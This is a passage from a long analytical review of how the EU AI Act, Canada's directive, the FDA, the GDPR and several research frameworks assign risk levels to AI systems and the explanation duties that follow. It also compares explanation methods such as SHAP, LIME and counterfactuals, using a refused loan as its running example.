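| Canada's questionnaire | Outside for a private bank; a federal loan programme would need a score | Outside, because there is no administrative decision | Outside for an ordinary hospital; a score is needed if a federal department uses the result to decide on a benefit |
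| FDA matrix | Outside | Outside | Applies if the results support a drug application; the risk depends on the other evidence |

Some differences are only matters of scope. Canada's directive governs federal departments, so it gives a private bank's lending no score, regardless of the potential harm. The FDA also regulates tumour-detection software for patient care as a medical device, under separate rules.

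The two frameworks differ more substantively in how they account for the people who work with the system. Suppose a radiologist reads every scan before seeing the software's result. By the logic of the FDA's matrix, the software has less influence than it would if it worked alone, so the model risk is lower. Under the AI Act, the software is high-risk in both cases. The provider can't use the exemption for systems that merely improve a completed human activity, because it doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk through a product.

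Under the FDA's two factors, the risk level for the refused loan would depend on how the bank used the score. The score has great influence if it triggers an automatic refusal, and less if an officer sees it alongside other evidence. The consequence for the applicant is the same in both cases.

Recommender systems that use the same technique can have different risk levels. A system that recommends shoes is minimal-risk. One that targets job advertisements is high-risk because Annex III lists that use under recruitment. A system that recommends music in a connected toy is part of a regulated product, but the European Commission doesn't consider it a safety component because a poor recommendation wouldn't endanger anyone.

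### Calculating risk instead

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* shows that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several possible meanings, so the definition does not give a single formula for risk.

The probability of a harm depends on whether it is measured for one decision or across many. Suppose a credit model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly refusing an applicant because it confused her records with someone else's. Over 10,000 independent applications, the chance of at least one such refusal is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. The estimate also depends on how the provider treats harms it has never observed. If it assigns them zero probability, it can lower its estimate by collecting less data.

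There is no common unit for measuring the severity of different harms. Courts have sometimes put a monetary value on violations of rights, as when an EU court awarded 400 euros for an unlawful transfer of personal data, but damage to freedom of expression or democracy has no obvious price. The paper therefore suggests ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with rights instead.

The expected risk, Σ P(E) × s(E), combines the probability P(E) of each harmful event E with its severity s(E). By this measure, a harm with a severity of 1,000,000 and a probability of one in a million counts the same as a harm with a severity of 10 and a probability of one in ten. Many people would reject that equivalence. The EU's legislators seem to have rejected it too, since they prohibited some practices regardless of how likely the harm was.

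*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* concludes that the Act implies a severity-first approach, in which an assessor identifies the most severe harms and then considers their probability. The order matters because screening for probability first might exclude a rare catastrophe. The paper also finds that the Act weighs harm against a system's purpose and the burden of regulation. For example, emotion recognition at work is generally illegal, but it is permitted for medical or safety reasons and is then treated as high-risk.

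If providers choose how to calculate risk, they can choose a method that gives their system a low risk level. The paper calls this "risk hacking" and considers it a danger under Article 6(3), which the paper reads as allowing providers to declassify systems whose harms are improbable. The European Commission's draft instead treats the four conditions as the whole test, with no separate risk assessment by the provider. This gives providers less room to choose a favorable calculation, but they can still describe a system's task as more modest than it is.

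### The case for fixed categories

Risk hacking is a good argument for assigning risk levels from a list of uses. It is much harder for a bank to dispute that its model scores borrowers than to dispute an estimate of how often the model harms people. With a list, the provider can also know the level before the system has users, when there are no data on actual harm. The level is the same in every member state, so a company doesn't have to defend a different calculation in each one.

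A list also lets a legislature decide which harms matter most. Whether unfair access to credit is serious enough to regulate is a political judgement, and it is better for elected representatives to make it openly than for a bank to make it by choosing weights in a spreadsheet.

The Act's risk levels are coarse. A score that decides whether someone gets a phone contract is high-risk, as is one that decides whether she gets a mortgage, although the Act scales its requirements to some extent within the category. A harmful new use can also stay off the list of high-risk uses until the Commission adds it. These limitations seem acceptable for setting a minimum level of protection, but they are a larger problem if a designer relies on the risk level alone to choose an explanation.

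### How reliably people assign levels

A list makes risk levels predictable only if people can tell which systems it covers. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies use AI, classified 106 business AI systems under the EU's proposed rules. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, but the classification of the other 40% was unclear. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had assumed 5% to 15% in its impact assessment. Most of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

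The study recorded how often the people classifying the systems were unsure, but it did not test whether separate teams would agree. The systems were not a random sample of those in use, and the rules have since changed. The Commission's draft examples and the narrower definition of a safety component should resolve some of the unclear cases. Still, 40% of systems being unclear is high for a method whose main advantage is certainty.

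The draft guidelines are also unclear about sole traders. They describe sole traders as natural persons (human beings, not companies), even in relation to their business activity. Yet in one of the Commission's examples, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business is not evaluating a natural person if it uses only business data. A bank that lends to a self-employed plumber, whose business and household money may share an account, could reasonably be unsure which statement applies.

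Canada's scoring is more consistent because the same answers always produce the same score. But people supply the answers, and a department assessing its own project has an incentive to reach a low risk level. A fair test of any of these schemes would give several assessors the same system and record how often they chose the same level and which facts they disagreed about.

### When actual use differs from intended purpose

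A system's risk level can be correct under the rules without reflecting how people use the system. The European Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information before deciding. But a busy official might read only the summary. If the summary left out the applicant's most serious symptom, the omission could determine the outcome. The system would still be exempt, because its risk level depends on what the official is supposed to do.

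General-purpose systems pose a similar problem, because a loan officer could paste an applicant's bank statements into a chatbot and ask whether to lend her money. The European Commission proposes to treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the marketing promotes those uses. The law firm Hogan Lovells says this approach could subject providers and deployers of chatbots and AI agents to the high-risk requirements.

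If the provider has clearly excluded credit decisions, responsibility may shift to the bank. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose and so makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider must normally help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the system was not to be made high-risk. The bank could then be responsible for explaining a model that it did not build and cannot inspect. It is less clear whether one employee's improvised use counts as a change of purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

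A model can also affect access to credit before anyone applies. Point 5(b) does not cover personalised marketing as long as the classification of customers plays no part in assessing their creditworthiness. A bank's marketing model might rarely show the bank's cheapest loans to people in a poor district. These people would have no decision to ask about, because the bank would not have refused them anything.

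The Act requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but mainly when managing the risks of systems already classified as high-risk. Canada's directive goes further in one respect by requiring departments to update the assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. Departments would have to update it for a new official use, but not when officials gradually rely more on the same output. The FDA's influence factor comes closest to measuring reliance, but it is still based on the role the company expects the model to play.

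Evidence from actual use would help check such descriptions. A bank could record how often its officers depart from the credit score. If they almost never do, they may be deferring to the score, or they may be reaching the same decisions on their own because the score is usually right. To find out which, the bank could have officers assess the same sample of applications with and without the score. If their decisions changed substantially when they saw it, the model would have a strong influence, however its documentation described human review.

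## What explanation each risk level requires

A framework has to specify which explanation duties apply at each risk level. The EU AI Act attaches most of these duties to the high-risk level. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* divides them into three layers: the provider documents the system, the provider equips the deployer to use it, and the deployer explains decisions to the people they affect, as when a bank explains a refusal to an applicant.

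| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | Authorities and outside assessment bodies | Before the system goes on the market, with later updates |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | Together with the system |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider, through the design; deployer, through its staff | The people who oversee the system | Throughout use |
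| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | The affected person | After a decision, if the person asks |

### Technical documentation

Annex IV requires the provider of a credit model to document the model's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model optimises for, and how relevant its parameters are. The documentation must also cover the training data, the test results and the foreseeable risks. The provider must also assess which technical measures would help deployers interpret the output. Small companies may use a simplified form.

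The refused applicant has no right to see this file, but other bodies can use it on her behalf. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can obtain it from the provider or the deployer. An equality body that suspected the model of disadvantaging foreign-born applicants could request the documentation to examine the model's design. The Commission's AI Office can directly order operators to explain the systems it supervises, which include many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

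### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, they also report performance for specific groups of people. The loan officer needed this information to decide how far to trust the score, and a counterfactual didn't give it to him.

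The duty to supply explanations of individual outputs is weaker. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could argue that it has nothing to describe if its model lacks such a feature. Output must still be interpretable, but the Act doesn't name a method or level of detail that would satisfy this requirement.

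Under Article 14, the system's design must enable the people who supervise it, in proportion to the circumstances, to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

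Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, read these provisions as promoting transparency by design over post hoc explanation. The provisions clearly emphasise design, but Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods" as an aid to the overseer, which leaves room for a neural network with a SHAP display. A bank that wants certainty could wait for harmonised standards, since a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from European Parliament Research, reports that the first such standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, appeared in October 2026 and that the others were still under development.

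### The affected person's right

Article 86 is the only one of these provisions that entitles the applicant herself to an explanation. It covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must believe that it adversely affects her health, safety or fundamental rights. If these conditions are met, the deployer must give her a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

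For the refused loan, the bank might explain that the model gave the applicant a high risk score of 0.794, that a loan officer reviewed the score and agreed with it, and that her existing debt was the main reason. It is less clear whether the bank must also say how much the debt contributed to the score, because "the main elements of the decision" could mean the factors inside the model or only the officer's reasons. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods* holds that legal explanations need not be fully personalised and may address an average customer. If so, the bank could use standard wording, but it would still have to fit her decision.

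The bank may also be unable to give a good answer. As the deployer, it owes the explanation, but the vendor designed the model and decided what information would come with each score. If the vendor supplied only a number and general instructions, the bank would have to build or obtain an explanation tool, or limit its answer to the officer's reasoning. A careful bank would settle in the purchase contract what information the vendor must provide.

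The right has several exceptions:

- It excludes systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply.
- It excludes AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.
- EU law, or national law that complies with it, can restrict the right.
- It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

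### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The online copy of *Article 86* at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date. The 2026 amendment postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the main duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the amendment did not change its date. Prajescu and Confalonieri give 2 August 2027, which doesn't match the Act's timetable.

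The right under Article 86 probably has little practical effect so far. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk applies only from 2 December 2027. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts systems already on the market before that date from everything in the Act except the prohibitions, and this exemption protects deployers such as the bank as well as providers. An applicant refused credit today on the basis of an existing model may therefore have no claim, and might not gain one in 2027 either.

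A court could disagree, because the legislators postponed specific sections but not Article 86, and Annex III names credit scoring clearly enough for a judge to apply the right to an explanation without the classification rule. But it would be odd to hold a bank to a duty that depends on high-risk status before any system formally has that status, and Article 111(2) is hard to avoid however it is interpreted.

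According to the European Union's explanation of Article 111(2), the exemption for older systems also covers later units of the same type and model, provided the design stays the same. A vendor that sold a credit model to one bank in 2027 could therefore sell the same model to another in 2029, and the second bank's customers might have no right under Article 86 and have to rely on data protection law instead.

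### Data protection law

The GDPR bases its duty to explain on how an organisation makes a decision and has no list of high-risk AI uses. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or the law authorises it. If the decision rests on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

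Articles 13, 14 and 15 also require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Articles 13 and 14, they must provide it without being asked, around the time they collect the data. Under Article 15, the person can request it later, including after a decision. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe the GDPR's right to explanation as implicit, and lawyers disputed for years whether it existed. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled that dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

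The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked for the logic behind the assessment, but Dun & Bradstreet resisted, arguing that it was a trade secret. The information she received suggested that her creditworthiness was good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court found that the company had not told her enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing that ruling declined to act. She challenged this, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

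The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

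The words "actually applied" affect the choice of explanation method. An explanation from a simpler stand-in model may be concise and intelligible, but if it departs from the real model, it describes a procedure the company did not use. The law therefore also requires the explanation to be faithful to the real model, although the Court did not say how to measure this.

A company that relies on trade secrets must still give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret.

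The Court had already widened the duty in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to contract with someone. A credit agency can therefore be subject to Article 22 even if a bank makes the final decision.

The two laws cover some, but not all, of the same decisions. A fully automated refusal of a holiday loan falls under the GDPR, although the European Commission's draft guidelines would not treat the model as high-risk. If a loan officer refuses a mortgage after weighing the model's score against other evidence, Article 86 can apply even though the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not. A patient whose radiologist used tumour-detection software may have the most at stake of the three, but probably has no right to an explanation under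 either law, because a person made the diagnosis and the software is high-risk only as a medical device.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making varies the explanation within its scale of four impact levels. The original version of 2019 set these requirements:

| Level | Explanation to the client | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | A general explanation of common results, for example in a list of frequently asked questions | The system alone |
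| II | An explanation on request when the department denies a benefit or service or takes regulatory action | The system alone |
| III | An explanation with every such decision | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | The same as Level III | A person makes the final decision |

All of these explanations are in addition to any that other laws require. A 2023 revision set out their content in more detail, including the system's role, the data and the criteria for assessing them, and the output with the information needed to interpret it. When a benefit is denied, the explanation also includes the main factors behind the decision.

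In the 2019 scheme, a higher level made the explanation more specific to the client and removed the need to ask for it. The explanation did not have to be more technical, which seems right, because someone who has lost a disability benefit doesn't need more mathematics than someone who has lost a parking permit. The step from Level II to Level III matters most to people who don't know that they can ask for an explanation. A department that used the deduction for mitigation to move from Level III to Level II also reduced its duty to explain, even if none of its safeguards helped clients understand the decisions about them.

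### Explanations as evidence of clinical safety

The AI Act and Canada's directive mostly treat an explanation as something one party owes another. Explanations can also be evidence about whether a system is safe, and Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes a framework for using them this way in England's health service. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the framework is not an official NHS document.

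Two NHS standards already govern the safety of health software. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy the software. Both require a log of hazards and a clinical safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. Neither defines what evidence about an AI model's reasoning should go into these files, so Gigiu adds five checkpoints:

1. *Hazard identification.* Developers use global explanations, such as SHAP values combined across many patients, to find biases and odd dependencies, and record them in the hazard log.
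2. *Validation and verification.* They check local explanations against clinical reasoning and add the results to the risk management file.
3. *Clinical evaluation.* Clinicians try out the explanations, and the evaluation report records whether they found them usable.
4. *Risk control.* The safety case links the explanations to the measures that reduce each hazard.
5. *Monitoring after release.* The organisation tracks whether explanations change over time, which may be a sign that the model or its data have shifted.

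Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Combined SHAP values show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and gives too little weight to lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The developers log the hazard, add data and retrain the model. SHAP then shows more balanced weighting, and LIME explanations of individual predictions match medical expectations.

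The example shows where each piece of evidence would go, but it doesn't test whether the framework makes anyone safer. Gigiu gives no figures for missed sepsis cases before and after the retraining, and a model can have more plausible SHAP values and still miss as many patients. The clinicians who review the explanations are hypothetical, since the study had no human participants. Gigiu acknowledges that no one has tried the framework in a live NHS setting, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses such as clinical documentation.

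Gigiu also warns that SHAP and LIME can give variable results, and treats their output as supporting evidence alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. Given this limit, the first checkpoint seems the most useful, because developers can test a suspicious dependency even if the explanation that revealed it is imperfect.

### Minimum scores for explanations

Muhammad and Yow (2026), in *Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework*, propose a stricter link between risk and explanation. An assessor gives the system three scores from 0 to 1. The risk score combines the likelihood and impact of harm with five other factors, such as the sensitivity of the context. The traceability score covers records of data, models and decisions. The explainability score is a weighted average of six components:

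- faithfulness to the model (0.20)
- logging of explanations (0.20)
- stability (0.15)
- coverage of relevant outputs (0.15)
- usefulness to the people who receive them (0.15)
- consistency across training runs and data splits (0.15)

The minimum explainability score rises with risk, from 0.50 at the low tier to 0.60 at moderate, 0.70 at high and 0.75 at critical. A system must also reach a minimum for traceability. The framework blocks deployment of any high-risk or critical system that misses either minimum, even if it does well on the other.

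However, strengths can make up for weaknesses within the explainability score. A system whose explanations get zero for faithfulness and full marks on the other five components would score 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, which is above the minimum for the critical tier. A bank could therefore deploy a critical system whose explanations were well logged, stable and easy to understand but didn't reflect how the model works. A separate minimum for faithfulness would prevent this.

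Muhammad and Yow tried the framework on five constructed scenarios involving three systems. The framework blocked a biometric access system with a risk score of 0.88 when its explainability score was 0.39 and allowed it at 0.75. A credit model with a risk score of 0.81 also scored 0.75 for explainability. According to the paper's results table, the bank may deploy the model with controls, but according to the text, the outcome is conditional and the explanations need to be better.

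Muhammad and Yow gave an intrusion detection system the same evidence scores in a laboratory and in an operational security centre. The laboratory version had a moderate risk score and qualified only for a pilot or controlled rollout. The operational version was riskier but, strangely, qualified for deployment with controls. This happened because the evidence was good enough for both risk tiers, and the higher tier allowed broader use.

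The overall "assurance adequacy" score has problems too. Muhammad and Yow define it as the risk score multiplied by the lower of the two evidence scores. For the credit model this gives 0.81 × 0.75, or about 0.61, but they report 0.782. Their figures for all five scenarios are instead close to the square root of that product. Under either formula, a riskier system with the same evidence gets a higher adequacy score, although they claim the reverse. These errors don't affect the decisions to deploy or block, which use the separate minimums.

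The scenarios show that the rules can produce different outcomes for different inputs, but not whether 0.70 is a sensible minimum, because no one compared the actual harm caused by systems above and below it. Muhammad and Yow leave that comparison, and trials in real organisations, to future work.

### Whether higher risk calls for more explanation

All these schemes except Gigiu's, which has no levels, assume that riskier systems need more explanation. This is reasonable because being able to find, correct and contest an error matters more when the error can do serious harm. Prajescu and Confalonieri give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an opaque model to look for fraud. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities told wrongly flagged families to repay their benefits.

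The severity of the harm justified a greater effort to explain the scores, but it didn't determine who needed the information or in what form. A letter to each Dutch family with the reasons for its own score might have helped that family appeal, but it would not necessarily have revealed the pattern, which was visible only across many cases. An auditor with a global explanation, or simply a comparison of error rates by nationality, could have found the pattern sooner.

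In some high-risk uses, an explanation at the time of the decision does little good. A passenger can't use one in the half-second before a car brakes by itself. Her safety depends on the quality of the braking system, and an explanation is useful only to investigators after a crash. Detailed reasons can also help people evade a fraud detector, as Beaudouin and colleagues point out. The AI Act doesn't always require more explanation where risk is higher, since it excludes critical infrastructure from the right to explanation in Article 86.

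A higher risk level is a good reason to require stronger evidence that an explanation is accurate, and to provide the explanation without waiting for a request. It doesn't reliably indicate how long or technical the explanation should be. Some critics argue that post hoc explanations are the wrong safeguard for high-stakes decisions.

### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use inherently interpretable models in high-stakes settings instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main objection is that post hoc explanations can't be completely faithful to an opaque model. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and no one would need the opaque version. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the model's behaviour for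 the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate than opaque ones, at least for structured data with meaningful variables such as income and debt. Her best-known example is a short list of if-then rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest in data from Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, the program in the Wisconsin sentencing case. She proposes that no one should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version of her proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how well interpretable ones perform.

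The most obvious objection to using interpretable models is that they work better for loans than for scans. A tumour detector takes in millions of pixels, none of which means anything by itself, and neural networks handle such data far better than short lists of rules do. Researchers have built networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples, but a doctor still has to judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant. Developing a good interpretable model can also take more time and expertise than training an opaque one.

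An interpretable model doesn't guarantee that a loan applicant gets the explanation she needs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and told to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She might plan to save the money by the age of 34, assuming that the advice will still hold then. With a complex model it may not, even though the counterfactual was correct when she received it. A decision tree can have the same problem. The paper's sample explanation for a loan applicant uses a decision tree and includes a warning that changes in job or number of dependants might alter the outcome. The tree's advantage is that the bank can find such conditions by reading it.

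Rudin's milder proposal, to compare an opaque model with a readable one, seems reasonable for credit scoring. The data are structured, the law already requires lenders to give reasons for their decisions, and the comparison would cost a bank little relative to the number of people affected. If the opaque model were clearly better, the bank could show by how much, and a regulator could decide whether the gain justified less reliable explanations. The AI Act does not require this comparison, although it would fit naturally in the technical documentation the Act requires.

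### The case for testing

The other alternative to explanation is to test whether the system works. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that, in medicine, current explanation methods can't reliably show whether an individual decision is right, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to establish safety. A heat map may show that a network looked at the correct part of a lung without showing whether it found anything meaningful there. *We Need Explanation Cards* notes their objection that such methods leave people to decide what the explanation might mean.

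Medicine already relies on testing in this way. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. They had good evidence that it did work, which mattered more to a patient in pain than the mechanism did.

Testing can miss dangerous errors, as a project on pneumonia in the 1990s showed. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, made of readable rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor who read the rule could see that acting on it would be dangerous. The researchers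 decided not to use the most accurate model, a neural network, on patients because it might have contained similar patterns that no one could read.

Defenders of testing can reply that they mean clinical trials, in which doctors act on the model and researchers measure what happens to patients. Such a trial could have detected the error, but only after some asthma patients had gone home untreated. Reading the model first was cheaper and safer. For a system that no one can read, a carefully monitored trial may be the best protection.

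Tests also measure a model's performance across a group, but the refused applicant wants to know about one decision. Suppose the bank proves that its model wrongly refuses only 2% of creditworthy applicants. That helps a regulator decide whether to allow the model. The applicant still doesn't know whether she is among the 2%, or that the bank recorded her income as 3,000 euros instead of 30,000. She could find that mistake in a list of the data used to calculate her score, without SHAP, a counterfactual or any other explanation method.

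## How the system limits the choice of explanation method

A list of the data behind a score can reveal a wrong income figure, but the bank needs an explanation method to show the applicant how the model used her income. The bank's system may rule out some methods. A bank can't use a method that reads the model's internal values if its vendor keeps them secret, and a method that needs thousands of extra model runs may be too slow for a decision at the counter.

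### The taxonomy in ISO/IEC TS 6254

In its technical specification TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025), a partnership of two international standards bodies, sorts the properties of explanation methods into four groups:

- *Explanation needs*: the audience's expertise, the activity the explanation serves, and how broad, complete and deep it should be.
- *Forms of explanation*: numbers, visual displays, text, structured output, examples and interactive tools.
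- *Technical approaches*: empirical analysis such as studying errors, post hoc interpretation, inherently interpretable components, and designs that make the system produce explanatory material as it works.
- *Technical constraints*: how generic the method is, how much of the model it has to see, and what it requires of the display.

The need for an explanation and the form it takes depend mainly on the recipient, while the system mostly affects the approaches and constraints. The specification is voluntary, and ISO/IEC sells it for 204 Swiss francs.

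In a March 2025 draft, ISO/IEC separated two meanings of "black box". A box is closed if outsiders can see only its outputs, and opaque if people can't understand its structure even when they can see it. A short decision tree behind a vendor's web interface is closed, but people could understand it if they saw it. A neural network with published weights is opaque even though anyone can inspect it. A bank can negotiate access to a closed system, but access won't make an opaque system understandable.

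The draft also distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which gives information sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not it played any part. If a model refused the applicant because of her postcode, her debt might still be a good justification. Either one can be an explanation under the draft's definition. The EU's Court of Justice seems to require a rationale, since it asked for the procedure "actually applied" to the person's data.

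### Shapley values

SHAP divides the difference between a model's output and a reference output among the input features. Suppose a loan model uses only income and savings, and a higher score is better. The score is 0.30 with neither feature, 0.50 with income alone, 0.40 with savings alone, and 0.80 with both. Income adds 0.20 if it comes before savings and 0.40 if it comes after, so SHAP averages the two.

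| Order | Income adds | Savings adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Savings first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two averages add up to 0.50, which is exactly the rise from 0.30 to 0.80. For n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

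A model trained on income and savings can't normally run without one of them. SHAP therefore fills in the missing value with values from other people, called the background data, and averages the results. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how explanation methods work, includes the background data in the record of a SHAP explanation because the choice of data can greatly change the contributions. If the bank used only approved customers as background, the reference score might be 0.70, and the contributions for the same applicant and model would have to add up to 0.10.

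Filling gaps this way usually assumes that features can vary independently. When they can't, SHAP runs the model on impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the contributions partly reflect how the model treats those combinations. The averages also hide interactions. In the example, income alone adds 0.20, savings alone add 0.10, and another 0.20 appears only when the applicant has both. SHAP splits that 0.20 equally, so income gets a contribution of 0.30 even though it would add only 0.20 for someone without savings.

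### Local surrogate models

To fit its simple model near one case, LIME needs the applicant's data in readable form, the outputs for many altered copies of her application, and a definition of "near". It then chooses the model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the bank's model, and π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. L measures how much g's outputs differ from f's on the weighted copies, and Ω penalises complexity. The result is usually a short list of features with positive or negative weights.

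LIME assumes that a simple model can approximate the complex one in the chosen neighbourhood. Suppose the score jumps once income reaches 30,000 euros, and the applicant earns 27,000. If the copies vary her income by at most 1,000 euros, the score stays the same and LIME gives income no weight. If they vary it by 10,000, LIME gives income a large weight. The applicant would draw opposite conclusions from the two explanations, and LIME has no way to determine which neighbourhood is right. Because LIME generates the copies at random, two runs with the same settings can also differ.

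Zhong points out another weakness that LIME shares with SHAP. Both methods compute explanations from the model's probabilities for altered inputs, and those probabilities may be unreliable.

### Counterfactuals

A method finds a counterfactual by minimising the distance d(x, x′) between the original case x and an altered case x′, while requiring the model's output f(x′) to be the desired outcome. The bank must supply the original case, the desired outcome, a measure of distance and a list of features that may change. The method returns one or more altered cases.

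The bank also has to choose how to measure distance. A model might approve the applicant if she earned 2,000 euros more or owed 5,000 euros less. The bank's scaling of the two features determines which change counts as smaller, but she may find the larger one easier to make.

The main failure is that a person may not be able to change an input that affects the score. As Zhong notes, the bank has to record which changes are possible and what effects they would have. The applicant could earn the extra 2,000 euros by changing jobs, but that would reset her time with her current employer to zero, and the model might lower her score as a result.

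### Rules

A rule-based explanation gives conditions for an output, such as "refuse if debt exceeds 40% of income and savings are below 2,000 euros". If the model is a rule list or a short tree, the rule can come from the model itself, and the bank needs only the model and the applicant's data to find the rule that applied. If the model is opaque, the bank can train a surrogate tree on past applications and the model's outputs for them, and read the rules from that tree.

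The two kinds of rule look identical, but Zhong records them differently because only the built-in rule produced the decision. A surrogate rule assumes that the tree imitates the model well for this applicant. The bank can partly check this by running both the tree and the model on her application. If the results differ, the surrogate's rule can't be the reason for her refusal, but even if they match, the tree and the model may have reached them in different ways.

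A built-in rule is accurate but may not answer an applicant's question. If she wants to know why the bank refused her but approved her brother, the bank also has to run his case and compare the two rules.

### Partial dependence

Partial dependence shows how a model's average output changes as one feature varies. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, classify it as a global summary. The bank takes a dataset of, say, 1,000 applicants, sets everyone's income to 20,000 euros, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. It repeats this for 25,000, 30,000 and so on, and plots the averages as a curve:

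PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, rest of case i)

Like SHAP, the method assumes that income can change while everything else stays fixed, so it can create unrealistic applicants. Its averages can also hide opposite effects. If a longer loan term raises the score by 0.10 for half the applicants and lowers it by 0.10 for the other half, the curve is flat, and an auditor might conclude that the term doesn't matter. The curve helps check a model's overall behaviour, but it can't explain an individual refusal.

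### What the system rules out

The methods make different demands on the system, including after the bank has updated its model.

| Method | Access required | Extra runs of the model | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, general version | Outputs, background data | Up to 2ⁿ feature combinations, each with many background cases | Recompute |
| TreeSHAP | Structure of the trees | Few or none | Recompute |
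| LIME | Outputs | One per altered copy | Refit |
| Counterfactual | Outputs; some versions need internals | One per candidate | Earlier advice may stop working |
| Built-in rules | The rules | None | Read the new rules |
| Surrogate rules | Outputs for many cases | One per training case, in advance | Retrain the surrogate |
| Partial dependence | Outputs, a dataset | Cases × values, in advance | Redraw |

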